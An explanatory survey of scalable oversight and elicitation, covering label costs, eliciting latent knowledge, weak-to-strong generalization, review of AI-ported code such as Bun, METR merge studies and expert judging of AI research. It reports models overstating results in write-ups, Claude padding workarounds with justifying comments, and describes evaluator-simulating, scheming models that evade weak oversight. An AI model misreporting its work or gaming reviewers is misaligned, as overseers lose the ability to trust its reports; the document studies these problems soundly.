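# Scalable oversight and scalable elicitation: getting useful capabilities from models when human labels are unreliable or costly

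## When human labels are wrong or too expensive: two responses

Scalable oversight is the study of how to train and evaluate AI systems when human judgement is unreliable or expensive. Scalable elicitation is the narrower study of how to bring out what a model already knows with a limited budget for human judgements. Both matter most in work such as scientific research and complex software, where an expert may need hours to check one answer and may still misjudge it.

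A label is a judgement attached to an example, such as "this patch is secure", where a patch is a small change to a program. Developers use labels to train and test models. In training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make labelled answers or highly rated outputs more probable. In testing, developers count how often the model agrees with labels they kept out of training. Wrong labels push the model towards mistakes in training and distort its test scores. If one in ten yes-or-no labels is wrong, a model that is always right scores 90%, while a model that matches every label, including the wrong ones, scores 100%.

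Sometimes nobody available can tell what the right answer is, or working it out would take a person more time than the project can pay for. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, traces scalable oversight to both the high cost of frequent human evaluation and behaviour too complex to evaluate, such as complex code or summaries of whole books. A bigger budget can buy more reviewer time, but it helps much less when no reviewer would recognise the right answer.

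### Competing definitions of scalable oversight

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, originally defined scalable oversight as a problem of limited access to the true objective. Its example is a robot that cleans an office. The user wants an office that would still please them after a few hours of close inspection. That inspection would take too long to repeat for every training example, so the developers use signals that are quicker to check, such as whether the user looks happy on walking in or whether the floor has visible dirt. A robot trained only on visible dirt can do well by pushing the mess under a rug.

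They propose combining a few evaluations of the true objective with many evaluations of an imperfect proxy. They frame this as a problem in reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. The agent sees its reward on a small fraction of its attempts, but the experimenters score it on all of them. The agent could learn from the rewarded attempts alone, but very slowly. The challenge is to learn almost as fast as if every attempt had a reward. In the variant that interested them most, the agent chooses which attempts to ask about. In every case, people can determine the right answer but can't do so very often.

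In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) focus instead on the judge's ability. They describe the problem as supervising systems that "potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task at ...". The goal is supervision, in the form of labels, rewards or critiques, that stays reliable after models pass broadly human-level performance. Such models may know things their supervisors don't, or may mislead them on purpose. Giving supervisors more time to check the work is little use if they can't recognise good work.

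*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) gives a more formal version, treating true human preferences as a function *f* that is hard for people to compute and easy for an AI. "Hard" here refers to how fast the work grows with the size of the problem. Early theory assumed that the human could solve problems in the class P, which take a computer a reasonable (polynomial) number of steps, and that the AI could solve problems in PSPACE, which limits memory but lets the number of steps grow exponentially. Given enough time, the human could solve any of these problems by brute force. But that could take longer than the age of the universe, so in practice the problem of expensive labels overlaps with the problem of wrong ones. The paper also questions whether an AI could solve every problem in PSPACE. It argues that even a superhuman system is unlikely to solve the worst cases, so one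 that seems to do so has probably learned something about the cases that arise in practice.

### Many actions and a small budget for each

The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris argued in 2024 that the more central case for scalable oversight is one in which AI systems take too many actions for people to study each one, though people could understand any single action given enough time. Shlegeris said that discussions of the topic focus instead on an extremely powerful AI whose actions have properties too subtle for any human to understand, a case he considers possible but less central.

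Suppose a company has 10,000 patches written by an AI and 500 hours of security engineers' time to check them, which is three minutes per patch. If a vulnerability takes an hour to find, the engineers will usually miss it, although any of them could find it given the full hour.

Some actions are so subtle that checking one would use up the whole project's budget, and for those, Shlegeris concedes, "we can't afford it" and "we could never do it" amount to the same thing. But a project with many actions to check will never spend its whole budget on one, so the budget per action determines which flaws get through. Shlegeris adds that much of the risk comes from early powerful models that are not far ahead of humans. Such a model's dangerous actions would be unlikely to survive an investigation that used the entire budget, but they could plausibly survive a three-minute check. This second point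 weakens as models pull further ahead of their reviewers, but the point about budget per action doesn't depend on it.

One reader objected that it is unclear what it means to understand a single action, since a left turn in a maze is good or bad only as part of a route. Shlegeris replied that the reviewer only needs to know how good the proposed answer is, not what the best answer would be. To judge a patch, the reviewer might read the request, the surrounding code and the tests the AI added.

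Shlegeris also distinguishes between too few labels and labels that arrive too late. Five engineers working 40-hour weeks need two and a half weeks to finish 500 hours of review. If patches need approval before they go live, the AI agents may sit idle while they wait. Late labels also hurt training that runs while the model is working, because they describe what an earlier version of the model did.

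### Two ways to spend the expert hours

The company can try to make each review better. It might give the engineers an AI assistant that points to suspicious lines, or have two AI systems debate whether the patch is safe. If this works, an engineer can produce a more accurate label in the same three minutes.

The company can instead take the quality of a review as given and ask how much a model can learn from the reviews the company can afford. The engineers might spend a full hour on each of 500 patches. The company then fine-tunes a model on those 500 verdicts, training an existing model a little further on this one task, and has it judge the other 9,500 patches. The company could also replace some expert hours with a larger number of cheap labels from less skilled reviewers.

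This is scalable elicitation, which Mallen and Belrose (2024) define in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* as "eliciting capabilities from pretrained models subject to labeling cost constraints". (A pretrained model has already learned from a large body of general data.) They adopt the quantitative view of oversight, which they credit to Shlegeris, and test how best to divide a budget between cheap and expensive labels. They observe that most earlier work had tried to improve the labels. Their motivating case is also insecure code, because expert labels for subtle vulnerabilities would be extremely expensive, especially if AI-written software looks unlike the code in which people have found vulnerabilities before.

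Assisted review costs more with every new patch, but a person looks at each one. With elicitation, the company can stop paying reviewers after 500 hours, but 9,500 patches then ship checked only by the model. That risk is reasonable only if the model can already tell secure patches from insecure ones and 500 examples are enough to elicit that ability.

### Eliciting a skill and teaching one

Elicitation gets a model to use knowledge or skill it already has, while teaching adds something new. Bowman and colleagues distinguish the two by effort, calling a model capable of a task if a small or moderate intervention, such as fine-tuning on a moderate amount of good data, makes it perform well.

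Mallen and Belrose offer evidence that the tasks in their experiments are elicitation problems. After fine-tuning on a few dozen or a few hundred question-and-answer pairs, their models often answered new questions, unrelated in meaning to the training ones, with nontrivial accuracy. So few pairs can't contain the answers to unrelated questions, so the best explanation, they argue, is that the models had already learned something close to the mapping from questions to correct answers in pretraining, and fine-tuning made them output it. The argument is good for the tasks they used, but they admit that most current benchmarks test abilities that are well represented in pretraining text. Pretraining text may not cover a new kind of vulnerability as well.

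Accuracy can't settle the matter by itself. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that a hidden ability and a missing one can look identical before training, and that accuracy can rise afterwards in both cases. They measure how much the model had to absorb from the labels on the way:

EDL = Σᵢ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n · L_test(θ*)

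EDL stands for excess description length. The term ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) is the model's loss on the *i*-th label just before it trains on that label. This loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct answer. In base 2 it is measured in bits, so a fifty-fifty guess has a loss of one bit and a confident correct guess has a loss near zero. L_test(θ*) is the finished model's average loss on new examples, and *n* is the number of training labels.

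Suppose two models both start at a loss of one bit per patch and finish at 0.1. The first model's loss stays at one bit for ten labels and then drops straight to 0.1, so its EDL is 10 × 0.9 = 9 bits. The second model's loss falls evenly over all 500 labels, so its excess loss averages 0.45 bits and its EDL is 500 × 0.45 = 225 bits. The second model therefore had to take in 25 times as much information to reach the same loss. Purely random labels give an expected EDL of zero, however long the training, because nothing in them carries over to new examples.

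The question "What is 2 + 2?" has several correct replies, including "4" and "a simple addition problem". A single example can be enough to show the model which kind is wanted, without having to teach it any arithmetic.

*Bits That Count*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, applied this measure to several model families on tasks from arithmetic to multi-step reasoning. Elicitation needed orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance, and often a few bits from a single example were enough to elicit a large part of what the model could do. Controlled experiments linked the difference to whether the model already had relevant knowledge.

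*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, from 2025, restricted the parameters that training could change. Adjusting 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the performance gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and adjusting thousands to tens of thousands closed 95%. Even at 32 bits each, 100 parameters hold only 400 bytes, which is very little room to store a new skill.

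But the same labels can elicit a skill from one model and not from another. In *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs*, also from 2025, fine-tuning on 29 worked solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 recovered substantial reasoning performance in a model with 32 billion parameters. Versions with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters improved slightly or got worse.

There is also a problem with the line itself. A language model gives some tiny probability to almost any text, so "the model could already produce this" is nearly always true. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, therefore ask what a model can produce within a finite budget of sampling and computation. Training that makes such behaviours more frequent is elicitation, and training that extends what is reachable is what they call creation. For reward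 training that stays close to the original model, the best new distribution over answers is

q(y|x) ∝ p₀(y|x) · exp(R(x,y)/β)

where p₀ is the original model's probability for answer *y* to prompt *x*, R is the reward and β sets how strongly training holds the model to its old behaviour. Say a correct verdict on a patch starts out 1,000 times rarer than a wrong one. It overtakes the wrong one once its advantage in reward, divided by β, exceeds the natural logarithm of 1,000, about 6.9. From outside that can look like a sudden new ability, though a team that could afford a few thousand samples would have seen the correct verdict before any training. A team that could afford ten would probably have missed it. Whether a skill counts as "already there" depends partly on who is looking and with what budget.

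### Eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an older and stricter form of the problem. In its example, an AI guards a diamond in a building called the SmartVault. A model predicts what the camera will show after each possible series of actions, and the AI carries out the series whose predicted video looks best to people. Some series replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the video correctly, the model must represent the tampering somewhere. The problem is how to train the model to report what it represents.

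One plan for getting honest answers to difficult questions is to add a component, the reporter, and train it on questions that people can answer confidently. But two quite different reporters would pass this training perfectly. A "direct translator" puts the model's own representation of events into human terms, while a "human simulator" predicts what a person would believe after watching the video. Their answers match wherever people are right, but when the tampering is invisible on camera, the translator reports that the diamond is gone and the simulator reports that it is safe. Mistakes in the training labels make the problem worse, because the simulator reproduces them and so fits the data better than the translator.

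Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, apply this to code. An engineer labels snippets as correct or incorrect and makes no mistakes. The model may learn to predict either whether code is correct or what the engineer would say, and these predictions differ only on code with flaws the engineer would miss. They prove that no training strategy based on feedback about behaviour alone can guarantee honesty, even with perfect feedback during training. If the evaluator makes mistakes that a model can learn, every model that performs optimally under all conditions simulates the evaluator, on their definitions.

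The guarantee is a demanding standard. The theorem about perfect feedback applies to training strategies that don't favour any one model among those that do equally well in training, and it shows that a dishonest model is possible, not how likely one is. Real training may favour the honest solution, and developers may be able to inspect a model's internals as well as its answers. Mallen and Belrose see their work as closely related to this problem, but they measure average accuracy for a given cost. For the company with the patches, a model could be right on nearly all 9,500 and still be wrong on exactly the ones the company's engineers would have misjudged.

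### Where weak-to-strong generalization belongs

In weak-to-strong generalization, a strong model trains on the labels of a weaker supervisor and becomes more accurate than that supervisor. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues studied this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) as an analogy for humans supervising models more capable than themselves. Researchers disagree about whether weak-to-strong generalization is a kind of scalable oversight or a complement to it.

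In *Scalable Oversight and Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Ansh Radhakrishnan and colleagues use "scalable oversight" in the narrow sense, for methods that strengthen the overseer. Weak-to-strong generalization instead gets the model to learn the right thing from a weak overseer, and they call the two "orthogonal approaches to the same problem". Jan Leike, a co-author of the weak-to-strong work, also treats them as complementary in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*. He argues that either would be enough if it worked perfectly, but that developers will probably need both in practice. Mallen and Belrose return to the 2016 definition, which covers anything that makes better use of limited supervision, including weak-to-strong generalization. Others object that weak-to-strong generalization is an experimental model of the oversight problem, not a method.

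Most of this disagreement is about terminology, and the broad definition is more useful for anyone dividing a single budget. But the two approaches do differ in risk. Leike warns that using weak-to-strong methods on tasks nobody can check involves a "leap of faith on generalization", and that a superhuman model would probably know when people were taking it. Radhakrishnan and colleagues also find it unclear how anyone could become confident in these methods if the model were scheming (deliberately working against its overseers).

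They still want researchers to combine the two approaches freely, and one of their proposals would suit the patches. A human rater compares two responses from a model, can ask the model to criticise both, and records a preference and their confidence in it. Training then uses only the confident comparisons. The critiques improve the labels, and the model has to generalize from these labels to the cases where the rater was unsure.

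## Checking AI-written software

In May 2026 Anthropic's model Claude translated Bun, a toolkit for running and building JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The original had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, who works at Anthropic, supervised the job alone and finished in 11 days, running about 64 copies of Claude at once at the peak. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the port added just over a million lines. An engineer reviewing 500 lines an hour, a brisk pace for a tool with 22 million downloads a month, would need about 2,000 hours, or a full working year, to read the port once.

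GitHub, the code-hosting company, similarly used AI to rewrite the program that runs its Copilot coding agent in Rust. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, says a rewrite of this size wasn't affordable before agents. The new version has over 800,000 lines and took about 14.5 weeks. Engineer's Codex (2026), in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, puts the cost at about $120,000 in AI usage plus roughly three weeks of Toub's time. Colleagues reviewed the work as it came in, but InfoQ (2026), in *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite*, counts only 128 pull requests (proposed changes to the main code), an average of more than 6,000 lines each. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, notes that no human read all 800,000 lines.

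Rewrites are also easier to check than most software. The old program serves as a specification, as Engineer's Codex points out, although agents tend to miss behaviour that nobody wrote down. In *I shipped Rust. I can't write Rust*, Danjou describes porting a command-line tool from Python by running the old and new versions side by side and comparing them. The model wrote both the code and the tests, but the old tool was the standard for correctness. Danjou kept each change to a few hundred lines so that a person could review it in one sitting. The migration took weeks, whereas generating the code without stopping for review might have taken a few days. A company with 10,000 new patches and three minutes to check each one can't use this method, because it has no old program to compare them with.

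### Tests as cheap labels

An automated test runs part of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Someone has to write the test, but each run then gives a pass-or-fail label at almost no cost. On one version of Linux, Bun's suite has 60,624 tests that make nearly 1.4 million comparisons. The tests are written in TypeScript, a language that Bun runs, so they worked on the Rust version without translation. Sumner merged the port only after every test passed on all six platforms, and checked that the tests were really running.

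Agents also use tests while they work. OpenAI's *Harness engineering* describes the company's agent, Codex, repeatedly changing code, restarting the application and testing it, often for more than six hours on a single task.

Developers can also use test results as rewards for training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several patches for the same task, a program runs the tests on each, and training makes the successful patches more probable. In one common scheme, a patch gets a reward of 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise, and the weight of each adjustment is the patch's reward minus the group's average. If two patches out of eight pass, the average is 0.25, so training raises the probability of each passing patch with a weight of 0.75 and lowers the probability of each failing patch with a weight of 0.25.

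If one of the two passing patches opens a security hole that no test covers, it still gets the same weight in training as the sound one. Once all eight patches pass, every reward equals the average, so every patch gets zero weight and the model can't learn anything more from the tests on that task, however much the patches differ in quality.

Tests cover only the inputs and conditions that someone thought to try. Bun's port passed the whole test suite, yet Sumner counts 19 known regressions, things that worked before the port and broke after it. The team has fixed all of them. One came from a check that Zig performs in every build. The compiler removes the nearest Rust equivalent from release builds, the ones users get, and this also removed a step needed for reloading web pages during development, though debug builds still worked. Another came from a placeholder number in the new code that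 cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, a limit that real projects hit.

### What maintainers reject

METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, has compared test results with human judgement twice. In *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The projects' developers had taken 1.3 hours per task on average. The agent passed the human-written tests 38% of the time, give or take 19 percentage points. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its patches by hand and found none ready to merge.

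| Fault | Patches that failed the tests (11) | Patches that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function wrong or missing | 100% | 25% |
| Too few new tests | 91% | 100% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

Patches that passed the tests were much more likely to do their job than those that failed, but were otherwise little different. Four passing patches are far too few to estimate a rate, and the reviewers didn't maintain the projects themselves. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing patch ready to merge.

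METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) used a larger sample and better judges. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source projects, and a patch counts as correct if it passes the tests. Four maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 patches by five AI models without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They would have rejected about half of the 265 patches that had passed the benchmark's tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions.

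To make that adjustment, METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. This time the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided every acceptance rate by 68%, so that a model with 34% of its patches accepted scores 50%. On this scale, test scores were about 24 percentage points higher than merge rates, compared with 35 points on the raw figures.

The 68% matters for anyone who plans to treat expert labels as ground truth, because experienced maintainers judging a familiar kind of work rejected almost a third of the changes that their projects had accepted. On average, they rated the human patches as about 90% of the way to being mergeable, so many of the disagreements were probably over finishing touches. They also reviewed old issues without the usual automatic checks, which may have made them stricter or less reliable than normal.

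The maintainers rejected some patches for style, but others because they broke other code or failed to fix the reported problem. On this benchmark, the tests were too lenient far more often than they were too strict. The maintainers also reviewed patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found that the tests had wrongly rejected a patch for only one issue.

The agents had one attempt each and no feedback, whereas a human developer would normally revise a patch after review. METR thinks better prompting might fix many of the faults. The newest model in the study was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, from 2025, and later models may do better. METR found that test scores rose about ten points a year faster than merge rates, which would mean the gap is widening, but the evidence is weak. When only models that were the best available when released are counted, the difference shrinks to about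 four points a year, with a standard error of 12.

### Broken tasks in coding benchmarks

A test can also be wrong about the behaviour it does cover. OpenAI had recommended replacing SWE-bench Verified with a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 as suspicious. AI agents investigated those, and a researcher, who made the final decisions, judged 200 broken. Software engineers separately reviewed the same 286 tasks, five to each task, and judged 249 broken. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation.

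Some tests required implementation details that the instructions never mentioned, so they failed patches that worked. Other tests checked too little of the requested feature and passed incomplete work. Some instructions left out requirements that the hidden tests checked, and others pointed the model towards the wrong behaviour. OpenAI traces many of these faults to the tasks' origins. Developers originally wrote the tests for one particular change, often after a long discussion, and did not design them to judge every other way of doing the same job.

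The best score on this benchmark rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the rest can contribute at most 70 points, so at least ten points of the top score came from broken tasks. The same faults would do more damage in training, where tests that are too strict penalise correct patches and tests that are too loose reward unfinished ones.

### Why security labels are expensive

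Test results are especially weak evidence of security, because attackers look for inputs that the developers didn't consider. A reviewer can show that a patch is insecure with one working attack, but the label "secure" means that no such attack exists, and a reviewer who finds none may have stopped looking too soon.

One bug in the Bun port came from the way the new Rust code closed a data channel. The code passed the channel to an outside library called libuv and called the library to close it. Libuv doesn't finish closing a channel immediately, and Rust automatically freed the channel's memory before it was done. Libuv still held the freed memory and was about to free it again. Such errors can crash a program, and attackers can sometimes use them to take it over. The code compiled and looked plausible, and the fix was a small edit to one line. To label the code correctly, a reviewer has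 to know how libuv closes channels and when Rust frees memory, and work out how the two interact.

Insecure patches may also be rare. Suppose 2% of the company's 10,000 patches, or 200, contain a vulnerability, and a three-minute check catches a tenth of them with no false alarms. The engineers then label 20 vulnerable patches insecure and the other 180 secure. Their labels are 98.2% accurate overall but wrong for 90% of the vulnerable patches. If they instead spend an hour on each of 500 randomly chosen patches, they will review about ten vulnerable ones. At $150 an hour, that is $7,500 per vulnerable example, or more if the engineers miss any.

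Public records of past vulnerabilities are a much cheaper source of labels. But they contain only the flaws that somebody found, so they probably under-represent the subtlest ones. Most of the recorded flaws also come from code that people wrote, and AI-written software may look quite different, a shift that worries Mallen and Belrose.

Bun went through a shift like this in 11 days. Many of its earlier bugs were memory errors that the Rust compiler rejects or that Rust's automatic clean-up prevents, at least where Rust's safety rules fully apply. Most of the regressions Sumner reports came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. A model trained to recognise Bun's old bugs would have trained on few examples like the new ones. The old kinds haven't disappeared, since about 4% of the Rust code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where the compiler allows operations it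 can't check.

### Models that criticise code

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) describes how OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a model that writes criticisms of code. Contractors inserted a subtle bug into code written by ChatGPT and described it as if they had just caught it in review. They then compared several criticisms of the altered code. Because they knew where the bug was, they could easily tell which criticisms had found it. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the contractors' preferences, then used reinforcement learning to train CriticGPT to score well on it.

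On code with naturally occurring errors, human raters preferred the model's criticisms to those written by people 63% of the time. The model also caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code, but it reported some that didn't exist. Contractors who worked with the model wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone. They caught about as many bugs as the model did by itself and reported fewer false ones.

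OpenAI could adjust the balance between bugs found and bugs invented. The system generated many candidate criticisms and kept the one with the highest value of

score = r + λ · n

where r is the reward model's score, n is the number of passages the criticism flags and λ sets how much each extra flag counts. A higher λ produces longer lists, with more real bugs and more false ones. For an engineer with three minutes per patch, a list of six suspicions leaves 30 seconds for each, and a false one that looks convincing may lead to a change that makes the code worse. CriticGPT also trained on fairly short pieces of code with bugs that a reviewer could point to in one place. Many serious flaws involve several parts of a program, as the one with libuv did.

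By 2026 a general-purpose model could do this work from instructions alone. For the Bun port, Sumner had at least two copies of Claude review each change that another copy had written. The reviewers saw the change but not the reasoning behind it, and their instructions were to assume the code was wrong and find out how. The reviewers caught the libuv bug before the merge. When Claude began adding long comments to justify workarounds, Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours.

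Sumner read a lot of the code and also checked whether the reviewers were catching real differences between the Zig and the Rust. Checking the reviewers is a much smaller job than reviewing a million lines, but it works only if their mistakes show up in the sample he checks. Nineteen regressions got past both the reviewers and the tests. One was a placeholder that limited file names, even though the comment above it described the number as a stand-in. The same model wrote and reviewed the code, so the reviewers may well have shared some of the author's blind spots.

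After the merge, the Bun team ran 11 rounds of AI security review. It also set up fuzzing, in which a program feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to the software and checks for failures. Claude proposes fixes for the failures it finds, and people review them. By July, 100 billion runs had led to only about 15 pull requests, few enough for people to read easily.

OpenAI's benchmark audit allows a more direct comparison between AI and human reviewers, because both examined the same flagged tasks. The agents' fault categories matched the engineers' in 74% of cases. They differed most over tests that checked too little, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks and the agent-led review in 4.1%. The true figure is unknown, and the engineers may have been too severe. If they were right, the agents most often missed the fault that lets incomplete work pass.

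This bears on whether AI reviewers could supply rewards for the qualities that tests miss. METR considers this an open question, and thinks the gap between test results and human judgement is less likely to be a lasting obstacle if AI judges work well. But training against a critic rewards flaws the critic misses, just as training against tests rewards flaws the tests don't cover.

The queue for human review can grow quickly. Piirainen, in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, quotes Sumner as saying that most of Bun's pull requests now "come from Claude prompting Claude". Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, counted 1,277 open pull requests from Bun's bot on July 9, 2026, and 2,475 on July 27. That is an increase of about 67 a day, and if each took 15 minutes to review, keeping the queue from growing would have required about 17 more hours of reviewing every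 day. Both writers are critics of the rewrite, and some of those requests may be duplicates or abandoned attempts. The Bun team still released the new version on August 20, with fixes for over 2,900 issues, according to Jarred, Ciro and colleagues (2026) in *Bun 1.4*.

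## Judging scientific research done by AI

Software usually comes with tests, even if they are incomplete. Much scientific work has no equivalent, and its only label is the opinion of other researchers. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) places research tasks on a range from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has a clear test of success, and experts agree on the answer. A fuzzy task has no such test, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result, as they often do about what a paper's findings imply.

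The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is about as clear-cut to judge as research gets. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with Claude and released it on November 20, 2026, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of an argument. One person reading 500 lines an hour, working full time, would need about 17 years to read it. Lean's community certified the proof as correct the day after its release, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). People still have to confirm that the theorem stated in Lean is the one Riemann proposed, but they only need to read the statement and the definitions behind it to do that.

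Bowkis and colleagues focus on hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which they define as "tasks without clear evaluation criteria, for which human judgement is systematically flawed". Other fuzzy tasks are easy to judge. For example, people rarely get it wrong when deciding whether a picture shows a bus, though nobody can say exactly what the criteria are. Adding reviewers can fix random mistakes but not systematic ones. If 11 reviewers are each right 60% of the time and err independently, a majority vote is right about 75% of the time. But if 60% of the field shares a misconception, a random panel of 11 will vote for the wrong answer about 75% of the time, and a bigger panel will do worse.

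### What expert answers cost

Expert labels can be expensive and unreliable even for questions with a single right answer. For *GPQA* (2023), Rein, Hou and colleagues paid PhD holders and PhD students to write 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Pay averaged about $95 an hour, including bonuses for questions that other experts could answer and people outside the field couldn't.

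On GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions written by experts, other experts in the same field chose the official answer 65% of the time, or 74% if one discounts mistakes they recognised afterwards. Skilled people from other fields scored 34%, where guessing would give 25%, despite spending over half an hour per question with full access to the web. Models have since overtaken the experts on these questions, but the figures still help show how accurate paid labels would be. A developer who hired one specialist per question would have got roughly one label in three wrong, and cheaper labels from skilled non-specialists would have been not much better than guessing.

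### Ten researchers and 135 proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which research proposals experienced AI safety researchers prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions, such as what research would help when a model resists known attacks in testing but falls for new ones in use. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience rated the proposals. Each proposal had four raters, who scored it from 1 to 5 on their own and recorded how confident they were. They then split into pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores.

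The first round of scores was almost useless as a source of labels. When researchers compared two proposals for the same question, two researchers' preferences matched 53% of the time. After the discussions, strongly confident preferences matched those of researchers outside the discussion 68% of the time. Neither discussion nor filtering for strong confidence achieved much alone, with agreement at 59% for strongly confident preferences before discussion and 49% for all preferences after it.

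For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and had scored them at least two points apart. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs. That left 92 pairs, and they estimate that other researchers would agree with 77% of the labels. The rating sessions took about 90 hours of expert time, or roughly one hour for each label in the final benchmark.

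The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of the labels. On 92 pairs, that is only just distinguishable from guessing, and the other models' scores, some as low as 41%, were not distinguishable from guessing. Swapping the order of two proposals shifted a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much credit to proposals that closely answered the original question, although they were instructed not to focus on that. Fable 5's match with the labels improved with more reasoning, from 48% at low effort to 60% at the maximum.

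Newer models haven't continued that improvement. In November Sarah Wang reran the test and reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (2026) that two newer models scored near chance and one below it. GPT-6.2 Astra is among the strongest public models, so general ability evidently doesn't ensure agreement with these researchers. The comparison with people is a little uneven, though, because the researchers could discuss each proposal with a colleague, while each model judged alone. The researchers also spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion.

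### Training on labels that experts dispute

What would 77% agreement mean for a developer who wanted to train a model on these labels? Suppose that every pair has a right answer and that each researcher finds it independently with probability *p*. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Agreement of 77% corresponds to a *p* of about 87%, and the first round's 53% corresponds to about 62%. On these assumptions, about 13% of the benchmark's labels are wrong, and a model with perfect judgement would score about 87%. A model can therefore legitimately score above the human figure of 77%, but not well above 87%.

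The labels could be better than that, because Baig and colleagues selected the labels for confidence but not the scores they checked them against. If those scores are right 80% of the time, 77% agreement implies that the labels are right 95% of the time. The labels could also be much worse, because all ten researchers came from two organisations. If they share a mistaken view about which research is useful, they will agree with each other and be wrong, and the agreement rate won't show the error.

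Transcripts of the discussions suggest which disagreements better labelling could fix. About 37% came from misreading, confusing text, ambiguity about the question or ignorance of earlier work, which more time might resolve. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would work in new settings, and experiments could settle some of those. In 21% of cases, the researchers weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently, and there may be no right answer.

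Filtering also discards most of the comparisons. The researchers made 353 comparisons between proposals for the same question after discussion, and only 19 passed the filters for confidence and score gap. Baig and colleagues got more pairs by comparing proposals written for different questions, which is sensible for a test. But a model trained on the clear cases will still have to judge the unclear ones when someone uses it to choose between projects.

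### Results that the original researchers rejected

Two studies looked at finished research instead of proposals. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions that human researchers had answered but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI (2026) asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. Despite thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups overstated these results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the human method.

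Two questions and one training method are a small sample. A more general problem is that these judges had help that most reviewers lack. Kirgis and colleagues could ask people who had already worked through the same problem, and Epoch AI had a number to beat. A reviewer with only the write-up would have had to detect the overstatement from the text or pay to rerun the experiments.

### Errors that survive review

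Bowkis and colleagues argue that such errors will become harder to find in automated alignment research, in which AI agents would establish that the next generation of agents is safe. They expect this even if the models aren't trying to deceive anyone, partly because training on human approval removes only the errors people notice.

Suppose that 100 research reports contain ten obvious errors and ten subtle ones, and that reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. They find ten errors and miss ten. Now suppose that training reduces errors at the same rates, cutting obvious ones by 90% and subtle ones by 10%. The next 100 reports contain one obvious error and nine subtle ones, and reviewers catch an average of 1.8 of the ten. The reports have improved, since about eight errors now get through instead of ten. But the number of errors found has fallen by 82%, and a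 developer who used that number to measure quality would greatly overestimate the improvement.

Agents may also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model being tested that the test is for scheming. A human researcher would be unlikely to do that, and a reviewer might never check file names. In the future, agents may also make arguments that rest on concepts no human reviewer can follow.

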